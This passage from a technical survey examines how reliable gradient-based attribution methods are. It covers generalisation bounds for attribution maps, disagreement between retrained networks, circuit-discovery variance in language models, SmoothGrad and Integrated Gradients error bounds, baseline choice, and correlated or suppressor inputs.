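Choi and Farnia, in *On the Generalization of Gradient-Based Neural Network Interpretations*, ask how much data a network needs before its maps are as reliable on new inputs as on the training inputs. They define the error of a map as its distance from the map of $f^*$, the network of the same kind with the lowest expected loss. The generalisation gap is the average error on new inputs minus the average error on the training inputs. For plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, they prove that with probability $1 - \omega$ this gap is at most of order

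$$c\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\omega)}{n}} + \frac{B R_w \log n \log D}{n}.$$

Here $c$ is an upper limit on the error, $B$ bounds the size of the whole training data matrix and $D$ is the largest dimension of any weight matrix. $R_w$ measures how strongly the layers can amplify their inputs. The corresponding bound for classification is smaller by a factor of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\prod_{j=1}^{i}\gamma_j\|W^j\|,$$

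where $\|W^j\|$ is the most that the weights of layer $j$ can stretch a vector and $\gamma_j$ limits the first and second derivatives of the activation function. In a ten-layer network, this factor is 10 if each layer contributes 1 to the product, and 2,046 if each contributes 2.

Choi and Farnia take this as a sign that accurate maps need more data than accurate predictions. The theorem doesn't prove this, because both bounds are upper limits and the true gaps could be much smaller. The theorem also excludes ReLU networks. A small gap would not make the maps correct, because a network whose maps are equally wrong on training inputs and new ones has no gap, and $f^*$ may have different slopes from $f_0$. The bound leaves out the distance between $f^*$ and $f_0$, which is why its exponent on $n$ does not depend on the number of input variables, unlike the exponent in Stone's rates.

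Choi and Farnia split image datasets into 2, 4, 8 or 16 separate parts and trained a network on each part. On CIFAR-10, as the parts got smaller, the rank correlation between different networks' attribution maps fell faster than the correlation between their predictions. The networks differed in training noise as well as data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the sample.

In a second test, on newer architectures, the researchers used a network trained on other data to alter images and measured how much this changed the original network's maps. As the training set shrank from a half to a sixteenth of CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the maps before and after the alteration fell from 0.37 to 0.28 for ResNets and from 0.31 to 0.23 for vision transformers. Because the test measures robustness to altered images, it is only indirect evidence about agreement between retrained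 networks.

Networks that started from the same ImageNet-trained weights had nearly identical GradCAM maps after further training on separate data. ImageNet is a much larger dataset, and Choi and Farnia attribute the similarity to the additional data. The shared weights are another possible reason, since the networks would also inherit the same mistakes from them.

Cross-validation is another way to vary the training data. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, divided each dataset into five parts and trained five networks, each leaving out a different part. For every image, they compared the map from the network that had not been trained on it with the maps from the four that had. They wanted the maps to be similar when both networks classified the image correctly and different when only one did. Their consistency score is 1 if a single threshold on the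 distance between maps separates these two cases perfectly.

On CIFAR-10, the plain gradient scored 0.15 for ordinary ResNets and 0.81 for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can't change by more than the distance the input moves. This limit rules out the steepest fluctuations in the output. Integrated Gradients improved from 0.11 to 0.60, while GradCAM's score barely changed. Maps of correctly classified images also became more similar for nearly every method. All the networks had an accuracy of about 78%, well below what ordinary ResNets can reach on CIFAR-10, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would hold at higher accuracy.

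Fel and colleagues suspect that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients appear more stable than they are because both multiply by the input.

### Tabular data

In tables there are fewer features than in photographs, and each has a meaning of its own, so disagreement between networks is easier to interpret. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained 500 networks per dataset with different random seeds and another 500 with the same seed but one training example removed. They then compared the gradients of 24 randomly chosen networks in pairs. The table shows what share of the five highest-scoring features two gradients had in common:

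| Dataset | Different cases, same network | Same case, new seed | Same case, one training example removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 20% | 27% | 49% |
| Seizure | 14% | 12% | 25% |
| Warfarin | 37% | 67% | 92% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 55% | 76% | 91% |
| Adult | 46% | 83% | 89% |

In the German Credit data, two networks agreed on only one or two of the five most important features for the same applicant. A single network's top five for two different applicants overlapped almost as much. Removing one of the 800 training examples replaced about half of the top five. Results were much more stable on the other credit dataset, from Taiwan, so instability in one dataset doesn't necessarily mean instability in another.

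Black and colleagues also prove that two classifiers can assign the same labels everywhere and still have unrelated gradients. They start with a bounded function $g$, whose gradients can be chosen freely, then add a large constant where the first classifier predicts the positive class and subtract it where the classifier predicts the negative class. The sign of the new function gives the same labels, but the function's gradients are those of $g$, except in a thin strip along the decision boundary where the function has to cross zero. The construction preserves only the labels, so the new classifier's probabilities could be very different, and comparing probabilities might reveal the change.

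Averaging helped here as well. Black and colleagues report that ensembles of up to 20 networks had about twice the agreement of single networks on their main measures. The formula for shared energy implies that gains from averaging must eventually level off. If two single networks have a correlation of $r$, two ensembles of $m$ networks have a correlation of

$$\frac{mr}{1 + (m-1)r}.$$

With German Credit's correlation of 0.28 between seeds, this predicts 0.85 for ensembles of 15.

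Attribution methods that draw random samples can also disagree from run to run on the same trained network. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates this effect from that of retraining by changing the model's random seed while keeping the explanation method's seed fixed, and then doing the reverse. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than sampling on small datasets such as German Credit, but sampling caused more on two larger datasets. The disagreement from sampling is Monte Carlo error, which an analyst can reduce without training another network.

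Retraining tends to change broad summaries of attributions less than exact rankings. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines networks that plan delivery routes, with four random seeds for each design. The gradients of two networks agreed on the most important stop only about half the time. They agreed on the most important family of features 95% to 99% of the time for attention-based networks, and about 63% of the time for some graph-based ones. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) reports a similar pattern in images, where correlations between attributions over a whole dataset were stable across seeds, although single maps varied.

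### Circuits in language models

Retraining a large language model dozens of times would be expensive, so researchers have instead measured how much gradient-based results vary when the model stays fixed and the prompts change. They did this for circuit discovery, the search for a small set of internal connections, or edges, that produces a particular behaviour, such as choosing a singular verb after a singular noun.

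The direct way to test an edge is to replace its signal with the one from an altered prompt and measure how the output changes. Doing this for every edge takes too long, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect by multiplying the gradient by the change in the signal. This method is gradient times input, applied inside the model. The analyst averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages.

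Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first computed the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small, an early language model. An edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so the SNR for a single prompt was often below 1.

Variation in an edge's score across prompts is less serious than an SNR below 1 across retrained networks. An edge may actually matter more for some prompts than for others, and averaging over prompts takes little compute. With a standard deviation equal to the mean and 1,000 independent prompts, the average score is accurate to about 3%. The circuit can still change, because edges with nearly equal scores can switch ranks around the cut-off.

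Méloux and colleagues measured how much a circuit changes when the prompts are resampled. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Over 100 resamples, three models and three tasks, the index averaged 0.56, which is like replacing about three edges in a circuit of ten. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which would allow about one replacement in ten. Circuits varied more in Llama-3.2 with one billion parameters, the larger of the two architectures they tested, than in GPT-2 small.

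The analyst's choices had even larger effects. For the instruction-tuned Llama model on one of the tasks, two changes to the settings produced a circuit whose Jaccard index with the typical circuit was only 0.09. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also warns that the method used to alter the prompts can change the circuit.

Better estimation can remove some of the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) improves a version of EAP that averages gradients along a path from the altered prompt to the original one. The older method multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an edge's signal. The new one multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step, so gradients count for more where the signal changes more. Circuits found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as with the older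 method, and often more.

Other differences between circuits are real. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups according to their sentence template. Circuits from different groups shared almost no edges, although the task was the same. Méloux and colleagues found fairly stable circuits after rephrasing prompts, with an average Jaccard index of 0.80, but they averaged each circuit over a whole dataset, which could hide such groups.

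### Can both maps be right?

One defense of attributions is that retrained networks are different functions, so their maps should differ. This is a good defense for an engineer debugging one network, and Woerl and colleagues accept it. They suggest that SHAP may have the lowest SNR because it is very specific to the features each network uses, and they say that variable attributions need not be wrong but are sometimes incomplete.

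The reply does not help a scientist who wants the slope of $f_0$, which has only one value at each input. A map can be faithful to a network that has learned something false. Fel and colleagues showed this with a common fidelity score, which checks whether blanking out high-scoring pixels changes the output as much as the map predicts. The scores hardly changed when they added noise to the weights in up to 30% of the layers, or when they trained networks with up to 30% wrong labels.

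Two different maps may both be useful to a scientist who only wants to know which inputs are relevant. If two inputs carry much the same information, one network may rely on the first and another on the second. Averaging the maps over networks would then reveal both inputs.

Different attribution maps do not prove that the networks reach their predictions in different ways. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares the top features of networks that predict the same class for the same input and cautions that low overlap is not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms. Two networks could follow the same broad rule and differ only in small, rapid variations in their outputs, which would be enough to give them unrelated gradients.

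## Do smoothing and path integration make attributions more reliable?

Retraining a network dozens of times takes a lot of compute, so analysts often try to get a steadier attribution map from the one network they have. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients averages it along a line from a baseline to the input. If the network's slopes fluctuate around the slope of the regression function $f_0$, averaging might cancel the fluctuations. SmoothGrad does this under explicit conditions. Integrated Gradients gives a reliable total attribution but does not reliably divide it among the features.

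### The gradient of a blurred network

Suppose we blur the network by replacing its output at each input with its average output over noisy copies of that input:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = E\big[\hat f(x + \varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Averaging first and differentiating afterwards gives the same result as the reverse order, so

$$\nabla \hat f_\sigma(x) = E\big[\nabla \hat f(x + \varepsilon)\big].$$

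The right-hand side is the limit of SmoothGrad as the number of copies $K$ grows. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the exact gradient of a different function, as *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves. The noise level $\sigma$ determines that function. It therefore also determines the value to which the map converges, as *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out. Blurring also removes the edges between the facets of a ReLU network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses this to extend a theorem about smooth networks to ReLU networks.

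All this applies only to averages of signed slopes. The zigzag network described earlier has slopes that alternate between 21 and −19, although $f_0$ has a slope of 1. Its signed slopes average 1, but their absolute values average 20.

A second formula for the blurred slope doesn't involve the network's slopes at all. Write the average as an integral, with $\varphi_\sigma$ for the density of the noise:

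$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \int \hat f(z)\,\varphi_\sigma(z - x)\,dz.$$

Now $x$ appears only in the density, whose derivative with respect to $x_j$ is $\varphi_\sigma(z-x)\,(z_j - x_j)/\sigma^2$. Substituting $z = x + \varepsilon$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat f_\sigma}{\partial x_j}(x) = \frac{E\big[\hat f(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon_j\big]}{\sigma^2}.$$

For example, if $\hat f(x) = 3x$, the right-hand side is $3E[\varepsilon^2]/\sigma^2 = 3$. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves this identity for any Gaussian noise. It also shows that the same numbers are the coefficients of the best linear fit to the network's outputs on the noisy copies, which is a simplified version of LIME.

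### Two bounds on the error

The identity turns a bound on the prediction error into a bound on the blurred slope. Let $e = \hat f - f_0$ again be the prediction error, and suppose that it is never larger than $\delta$ in size. The blurred slope of $e$ is then at most

$$\frac{\delta\,E|\varepsilon_j|}{\sigma^2} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma} \approx 0.8\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the bound is 0.08. In the sine wave example from the first section, which had the same $\delta$, the plain gradient was off by 100. The argument works in every direction, so the same bound applies to the length of the whole error vector, however many features there are. The constant can't be improved, because the error in the blurred slope equals the bound when the network's predictions are 0.01 too low everywhere below the input's value of a feature and 0.01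 too high everywhere above it.

The bound compares the blurred network with a blurred $f_0$, but the scientist wants the slope of $f_0$ itself. If the gradient of $f_0$ changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, blurring moves it by at most

$$\beta\,E\|\varepsilon\| \le \beta\sigma\sqrt d.$$

More noise reduces the first error and increases the second. The table adds the two bounds for $\delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$:

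| Number of features | Total error bound at σ = 0.1 | Best σ | Total error bound at the best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.089 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.050 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.028 | 0.56 |
| 150,528 (a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels) | 39 | 0.0045 | 3.5 |

The second bound is often loose. If $f_0$ is quadratic, its slope changes at a constant rate, so the changes on opposite sides of $x$ cancel and blurring doesn't change the slope. But the factor $\sqrt d$ can't always be removed. The function $x_1\|x\|/2$ has $\beta = 1$ and zero slope at the origin, but its blurred slope there is about half the bound when $d$ is large.

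The similar bound for the plain gradient, $2\sqrt{\delta M}$, excluded ReLU networks because it required $M$ to limit the curvature of the prediction error. The SmoothGrad bound requires only $f_0$ to be smooth, so it can cover ReLU networks. If the largest prediction error of a ReLU network shrank at Stone's rate for functions with two derivatives, $n^{-2/(4+d)}$, and the analyst reduced $\sigma$ like $n^{-1/(4+d)}$, the SmoothGrad error would shrink at Stone's rate for slopes, $n^{-1/(4+d)}$. SmoothGrad can therefore correct the gradient of a network whose predictions are accurate but fluctuate around $f_0$.

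Smoothing also limits how quickly the map changes between neighbouring inputs. If the network's slope is never steeper than $G$, the gradient of the blurred network changes by at most $0.8\,G/\sigma$ per unit of distance. Agarwal and colleagues state this result with 0.5 in place of 0.8, but 0.5 is too small because the slope of the blurred function $|x|$, for which $G = 1$, changes at a rate of about $0.8/\sigma$ near zero. Günther and colleagues require a limit on curvature for a gradient to be informative. Smoothing provides such a limit, but the resulting gradient describes the blurred network, not the original.

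### Accuracy on inputs that nobody has seen

The first bound requires accurate predictions on the noisy copies, which a test on ordinary held-out data does not check. In high dimensions, almost all noise vectors have a length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$. For the colour image in the table and $\sigma = 0.1$, that is about 39, so hardly any copy is close to the original. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% gave the best-looking maps for their classifier. Unless the training set contained photographs with similar noise, nothing in the data ensures that the network's predictions on the noisy copies are accurate. If the error on those copies can be as large as 1, the bound rises from 0.08 to 8.

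It may not even be clear what the right output would be, since $f_0$ can be undefined for images that never occur.

Training on noisy copies of the inputs would make the network more accurate on those copies, and Smilkov and colleagues report that it also makes the maps cleaner. But the network then learns the average outcome given the noisy input, which is a different function from $f_0$. For example, if a single feature follows a standard normal distribution and $f_0(x) = x$, the network learns a slope of $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ instead of 1. This slope is 0.99 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.5 for $\sigma = 1$.

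### Averaging slopes or averaging outputs

With $K$ noisy copies, the Monte Carlo error in one feature's score is the standard deviation of its slope across the copies divided by $\sqrt K$. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a number of copies proportional to

$$\left(\frac{G}{\tau}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\omega}$$

is enough to bring the error of the whole map below $\tau$ with probability $1-\omega$. The number of features has little influence on this, but steep slopes are costly. In the sine-wave example, the slope has a standard deviation of about 71 across the copies. Reducing the Monte Carlo error to 0.08, the size of the first bound, would take about 780,000 copies.

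The analyst could average outputs instead, using

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \frac{\big(\hat f(x+\varepsilon_k) - \hat f(x)\big)\,\varepsilon_{k,j}}{\sigma^2}.$$

Subtracting $\hat f(x)$ leaves the expected value unchanged and removes much of the noise. The wiggle hardly affects the outputs, so at $x = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ about 310 copies are enough for the same accuracy.

This advantage disappears when there are many features. For a linear network with slope vector $g$, the expected squared error of the whole map is $(d+1)\|g\|^2/K$, because each score includes noise from all the other features. A relative error of 10% requires $100(d+1)$ copies, or 15 million for the colour image, whereas a single gradient would be exact. The corresponding theorem for the linear fit has an extra factor of $d$. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, SmoothGrad converged with fewer copies than the linear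 fit, and both needed far fewer than the theorems suggest.

### Stability and fidelity

SmoothGrad might also make the maps of different networks more alike. *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) proves an upper limit on how much replacing one training example can change a map. For SmoothGrad, the limit falls as the noise increases, in proportion to $\sigma^{-1/(1+q)}$, where $q$ depends on the learning rate and on the curvature of the training loss. The improvement is close to the factor of $1/\sigma$ given in the paper's introduction only if $q$ is close to zero. With $q = 9$, doubling the noise lowers the limit by just 7%.

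Ye and Farnia call the distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient the fidelity error, and prove it is at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt d$. This bound has the same form as the second bound above, with the network in place of $f_0$.

To measure the trade-off, they trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their maps, with a noise level of 15% of the pixel range and 100 noisy copies. The overlap is the number of pixels in both maps' top 500 divided by the number in at least one of them:

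| Networks compared | Method | Overlap without smoothing | Overlap with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, separate training data | Plain gradient | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| ResNet50, separate training data | Integrated Gradients | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| ResNet50, different training recipes | Plain gradient | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T, a transformer | Plain gradient | 0.025 | 0.068 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap in most of these comparisons, but from a low level. For the plain gradient in the first row, the two networks shared about 57 of their top 500 pixels before smoothing and about 109 after. Structural similarity improved less, from 0.163 to 0.227, and did not improve for two of the newer architectures.

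Ye and Farnia also found that the distance between the two networks' maps fell steadily as the noise increased. This is weaker evidence, because blurring a function tends to shrink its slopes. With enough noise, both maps are close to zero everywhere, so the distance between them is small whether or not they highlight the same pixels. The overlap of the top pixels doesn't have this problem because it ignores the size of the scores.

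Ye and Farnia recommend fidelity for debugging and stability for scientific discovery. But stability alone is not enough for discovery, because two networks can have the same smoothed slope even when smoothing has moved it away from the slope of $f_0$.

### A reliable total and an unreliable split

Integrated Gradients scores add up to $\hat f(x) - \hat f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. If both predictions are within $\delta$ of the truth, the total is within $2\delta$ of $f_0(x) - f_0(x')$. This bound requires no assumption about curvature, but the network must be accurate at the baseline, which could be a black image unlike anything in the training data.

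The individual scores have no such protection. Take two features, an input of $(1, 1)$ and a baseline of $(0, 0)$, and add to an otherwise perfect network the wiggle

$$e(x_1, x_2) = \eta\,\sin\!\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\eta^2}\right).$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, this changes no prediction by more than 0.01. Its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial e}{\partial x_1} = \frac{1}{\eta}\cos\!\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\eta^2}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial e}{\partial x_2} = -\frac{1}{\eta}\cos\!\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\eta^2}\right).$$

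The two features are always equal on the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so the cosine is always 1. The wiggle then adds 100 to the first feature's score and subtracts 100 from the second's. Decreasing $\eta$ improves the predictions but makes these scores worse.

Checking the predictions along the path would not reveal the errors in the scores, because the predictions there are all exactly right. The usual check on the numerical integration, which compares the sum of the scores with the difference between the two predictions, would also miss them, because the errors of +100 and −100 cancel. Predictions along the path determine only the slope in the direction of the path. How the difference is split among the features also depends on slopes in other directions, which can be wrong even if every prediction on the path is right.

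Integration removes some errors. If the prediction error is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every score is a difference between two predictions, so it is off by at most $2\delta$. A fast sine wave in $x_1$ alone would therefore add little error to the scores. The scores can have large errors only if the prediction error involves several features jointly.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, propose a continuity requirement that rules out this kind of failure. If a sequence of models converges uniformly to a given model, their attributions should converge to that model's attributions. They show that a linear method with this property must be a weighted integral of the model's outputs, with weights that do not depend on the model. SmoothGrad has this form, since its weights are the noise density times $\varepsilon_j/\sigma^2$, but the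 wiggle shows that Integrated Gradients does not.

Some methods satisfy both completeness and this kind of continuity. *FRInGe* (2026) describes one called Baseline Shapley, which switches features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages over all possible orders. With two features, the first one's score is

$$\tfrac12\big[\hat f(1,0) - \hat f(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\hat f(1,1) - \hat f(0,1)\big].$$

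The wiggle changes this score by only 0.003, and prediction errors below $\delta$ can change it by at most $2\delta$. However, the network now has to be accurate at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, combinations that may never occur. The exact calculation also needs $2^d$ predictions.

Alternatively, the analyst can blur the network first and then integrate its gradient. The first bound then applies at every point on the path, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ the wiggle adds an error of at most 0.08 to each score instead of 100. The scores add up to the difference between the blurred network's predictions at the two ends of the path.

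### Choosing a baseline

In the example, moving the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(0.1, 0)$ reduces the errors from ±100 to 0.07 and −0.08. The new path crosses the ripples of the wiggle instead of running along them.

The choice of baseline matters even when the network is perfect. For $f_0(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ and the input $(1,1)$, the baseline $(0,0)$ gives each feature a score of 0.5, while the baseline $(0,1)$ gives the first feature 1 and the second 0. Both answers are correct because each baseline defines a different estimand. More data will not show which baseline to use. The path also matters. Going from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ through $(0,1)$ also gives scores of 1 and 0.

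*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes clear which question the attribution answers. The paper also warns that the average of the data, a common baseline, may be a state that never occurs.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measures the effect of the baseline on 500 ImageNet photographs. Its score, DiffID, is higher when removing or restoring a map's top pixels changes the output more. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own method, which follows a different path, varied much less, between 0.314 and 0.345.

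Such scores also depend on a baseline, because a removed pixel needs a replacement value. For a linear model, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients score best on a common deletion test when zeros replace the removed pixels, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best when uniform noise replaces them. A ranking of attribution methods may therefore depend more on the replacement value than on the methods themselves.

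Expected Gradients averages the scores over many baselines, usually drawn from the data, instead of relying on one. If the baselines in the wiggle example are spread evenly over the unit square, the error in the first feature's score falls from 100 to about 0.016 on average. The scores for single baselines have a standard deviation of about 1, so 100 random baselines leave a Monte Carlo error of about 0.1. Averaging works here only because the baselines vary in the right direction. If the two features are equal in all the data, every baseline is on the diagonal, and the wiggle still contributes tens or more to the score of a typical input far from the average.

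### Shifting the inputs

Attributions can also depend on an arbitrary choice of how to encode the data. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this with a network that classifies images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate, which gave a second network with the same weights and the same output for every image.

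The plain gradient was identical for the two networks, but gradient times input changed because it multiplies the same slope by a different input value. For example, if the output rises by 0.1 per degree, a temperature of 20 degrees Celsius scores 2, but the same temperature in kelvins scores 29.3.

Integrated Gradients failed the test with a baseline of zeros, which stands for black in the first encoding and white in the second. It passed when the baseline was the lowest pixel value in the data, which is black in both. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the pixels by a checkered pattern instead of a constant, and the pattern appeared on the maps even with the black baseline. With another shift, they made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. SmoothGrad got the same result as the method whose maps it averaged.

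These failures occur when the data are shifted but the baseline is not. If the analyst applies the same shift to both, the path shifts with them and the Integrated Gradients scores stay the same, whatever the shift's pattern. The analyst should therefore choose a baseline for what it represents, such as a black image or a healthy patient, and convert it whenever the encoding changes. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data, which would have undone the shifts in their tests, but they caution that this does not work for every transformation.

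The plain gradient depends on the input's units, a weakness that shifting the input does not expose. Converting a temperature input from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides its gradient score by 1.8, but leaves the Integrated Gradients scores unchanged if the analyst also converts the baseline.

### Consistent estimates from queries alone

An outside auditor may be able to query a network but not compute its gradients. Luo, Barut and Jin, in *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation*, study what such a person can estimate, and unlike most work on saliency maps, they begin by defining an estimand. They add random noise $z$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to an image $x$ and look for the linear function that best predicts the change in the output:

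$$\gamma = \arg\min_g\, E\Big[\big(\hat f(x+z) - \hat f(x) - g^\top z\big)^2\Big] = \Sigma^{-1}E\Big[\big(\hat f(x+z) - \hat f(x)\big)\,z\Big].$$

$\gamma$ is called the linearly estimated gradient, or LEG. With independent Gaussian noise, it equals the SmoothGrad limit, by the identity above. Averaging over $K$ queries estimates it, but for an image with $p$ pixels the error is of order $\sqrt{p/K}$, so large images require too many queries.

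Luo and colleagues speed this up by assuming that the true map consists of a few flat patches, so that most neighbouring pixels have the same score. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Query the network on $K$ noisy images and record each change in the output, $y_i = \hat f(x + z_i) - \hat f(x)$.
2. Average the products $y_i z_i$. For the true map $\gamma$, this average should be close to $\Sigma\gamma$.
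3. Among all maps $g$ for which $\Sigma g$ is close enough to the average, choose the one with the smallest total variation, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels.

The last step is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly:

$$\min_g \|Dg\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big\|(D^+)^\top\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K y_i z_i - \Sigma g\Big)\Big\|_\infty \le L.$$

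The matrix $D$ takes the differences between neighbouring pixels, $D^+$ is its pseudo-inverse, and $L$ sets the tolerance. Computing the solution for a 28 × 28 grid took less than three seconds on an ordinary computer.

Luo and colleagues conclude that about $s\sqrt p$ queries are enough, ignoring logarithms, if only $s$ pairs of neighbours have different scores. For a 28 × 28 grid with $s = 50$, that would be 1,400. This count also ignores the smallest positive singular value of $D$, which is in the denominator of their error bound and is about $\pi/\sqrt p$ for a square image. Including it multiplies the required number of queries by about $p/10$, which is about 80 for the 28 × 28 grid and grows with the image. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so fewer queries may be enough in practice. In their experiments, they used 6,000 queries per image and treated patches of 8 × 8 pixels as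 single features.

The flat-patch assumption may be wrong. If the network's true map is speckled, $s$ is close to the total number of neighbouring pairs, about $2p$, and the bound offers no improvement. The linear program still favours a smooth map, so a smooth result is not evidence that the assumption holds. The theorem also guarantees recovery of the map only up to a constant added to every pixel, which the analyst has to estimate separately.

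Luo and colleagues recommend correlated noise with sharp contrasts between regions because it reduces the number of queries their theorem requires. But they acknowledge that changing the noise also changes the estimand, because $\gamma$ depends on $\Sigma$.

"Statistically consistent" here means that the estimate approaches $\gamma$, a property of the trained network, as the number of queries grows. The number of training examples $n$ does not appear in the theorem. If the noise is independent with $\sigma = 0.02$ (roughly the level in Luo and colleagues' experiments) and predictions on the noisy images are off by up to 0.01, $\gamma$ can differ from the blurred slope of $f_0$ by up to 0.4, and more queries will not reduce this difference.

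## What do gradients mean when the data are not independent?

Inputs can depend on each other, as height and weight do, and so can observations, such as two scans of the same patient. Dependence between inputs can leave some slopes undetermined by the data, or give them a meaning that readers don't expect. Dependence between observations does not change what a slope means, but it usually reduces the information in a sample of a given size.

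### Inputs that nearly copy each other

Take a linear model $Y = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \text{noise}$ in which both inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. The slope $b_1$ describes a change in $x_1$ while $x_2$ stays fixed. Only the part of $x_1$ that $x_2$ cannot predict helps to estimate it. This part is $x_1 - \rho x_2$, which has variance $1 - \rho^2$. With $n$ independent observations and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the least-squares estimate of $b_1$ therefore has a variance of about

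$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho^2)}.$$

When the correlation between inputs is 0.99, the variance of the estimated slope is about 50 times as large as for uncorrelated inputs, so the analyst needs about 50 times as much data for the same accuracy. With $\sigma = 1$ and 1,000 observations, this correlation raises the standard error of the slope from 0.03 to 0.22.

The errors in the two slopes largely cancel when the slopes are added. In this example, the sum $b_1 + b_2$ has a standard error of only 0.03, while the difference $b_1 - b_2$ has a standard error of 0.45. We can therefore estimate precisely how the outcome changes when both inputs rise together, but the data give little information about how to divide that change between them.

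If two inputs are exact copies, no amount of data can determine how the slope is split between them, so the split depends on the training procedure. In a network trained by plain gradient descent, the first-layer weights of the two inputs receive the same update at every step. The difference between these weights stays at its random starting value, and the final slopes partly reflect that value. Weight decay shrinks the difference towards zero, which would eventually give both inputs the same slope.

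*The Attribution Impossibility* examines how this kind of ambiguity affects rankings of features by overall importance. It assumes that every pair of features within a group has the same correlation, and that training can produce, for each feature in the group, a model in which that feature ranks first. No single ranking can then agree with every model unless it allows ties. The paper justifies the second assumption by symmetry, since random subsampling could favour any of several interchangeable features. A training procedure that splits the credit evenly, as weight decay does for exact copies, would not satisfy that assumption.

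One remedy is to score correlated inputs together. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) suggests treating two strongly correlated predictors as one, partly because changing one without the other can produce combinations outside the data, where the fitted model is unreliable. The equivalent for gradients is the slope along the direction in which the inputs move together. In the linear example, this slope is the sum $b_1 + b_2$, which the data determine well.

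### An input that cancels noise

A slope can mislead a reader even when it has no error at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recording. One sensor picks up a signal of interest together with a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the disturbance:

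$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{disturbance}, \qquad x_2 = \text{disturbance}, \qquad Y = \text{signal}.$$

The best predictor is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers the signal exactly. Its slope in $x_2$ is −1, equal in magnitude to its slope in $x_1$, even though the second sensor's readings are independent of the outcome. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor because it suppresses unwanted variation in another input.

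The −1 is the correct slope of the regression function $f_0$, so more data would not change it. The second sensor is relevant because $f_0$ depends on it when $x_1$ is held fixed, and a test of conditional relevance should detect this dependence.

In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the suppressor $x_2$ gets twice the weight of the informative input $x_1$. The two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 in $x_1$ and the same mean in $x_2$, and the best classifier uses $x_1 + 2x_2$. Adding $2x_2$ to $x_1$ reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and raises the correlation with the class label from 0.83 to 0.92. The factor of two partly reflects the choice of units, because $x_2$ varies much less than $x_1$. When both inputs are scaled to unit standard deviation, $x_1$ has more than twice the weight of $x_2$.

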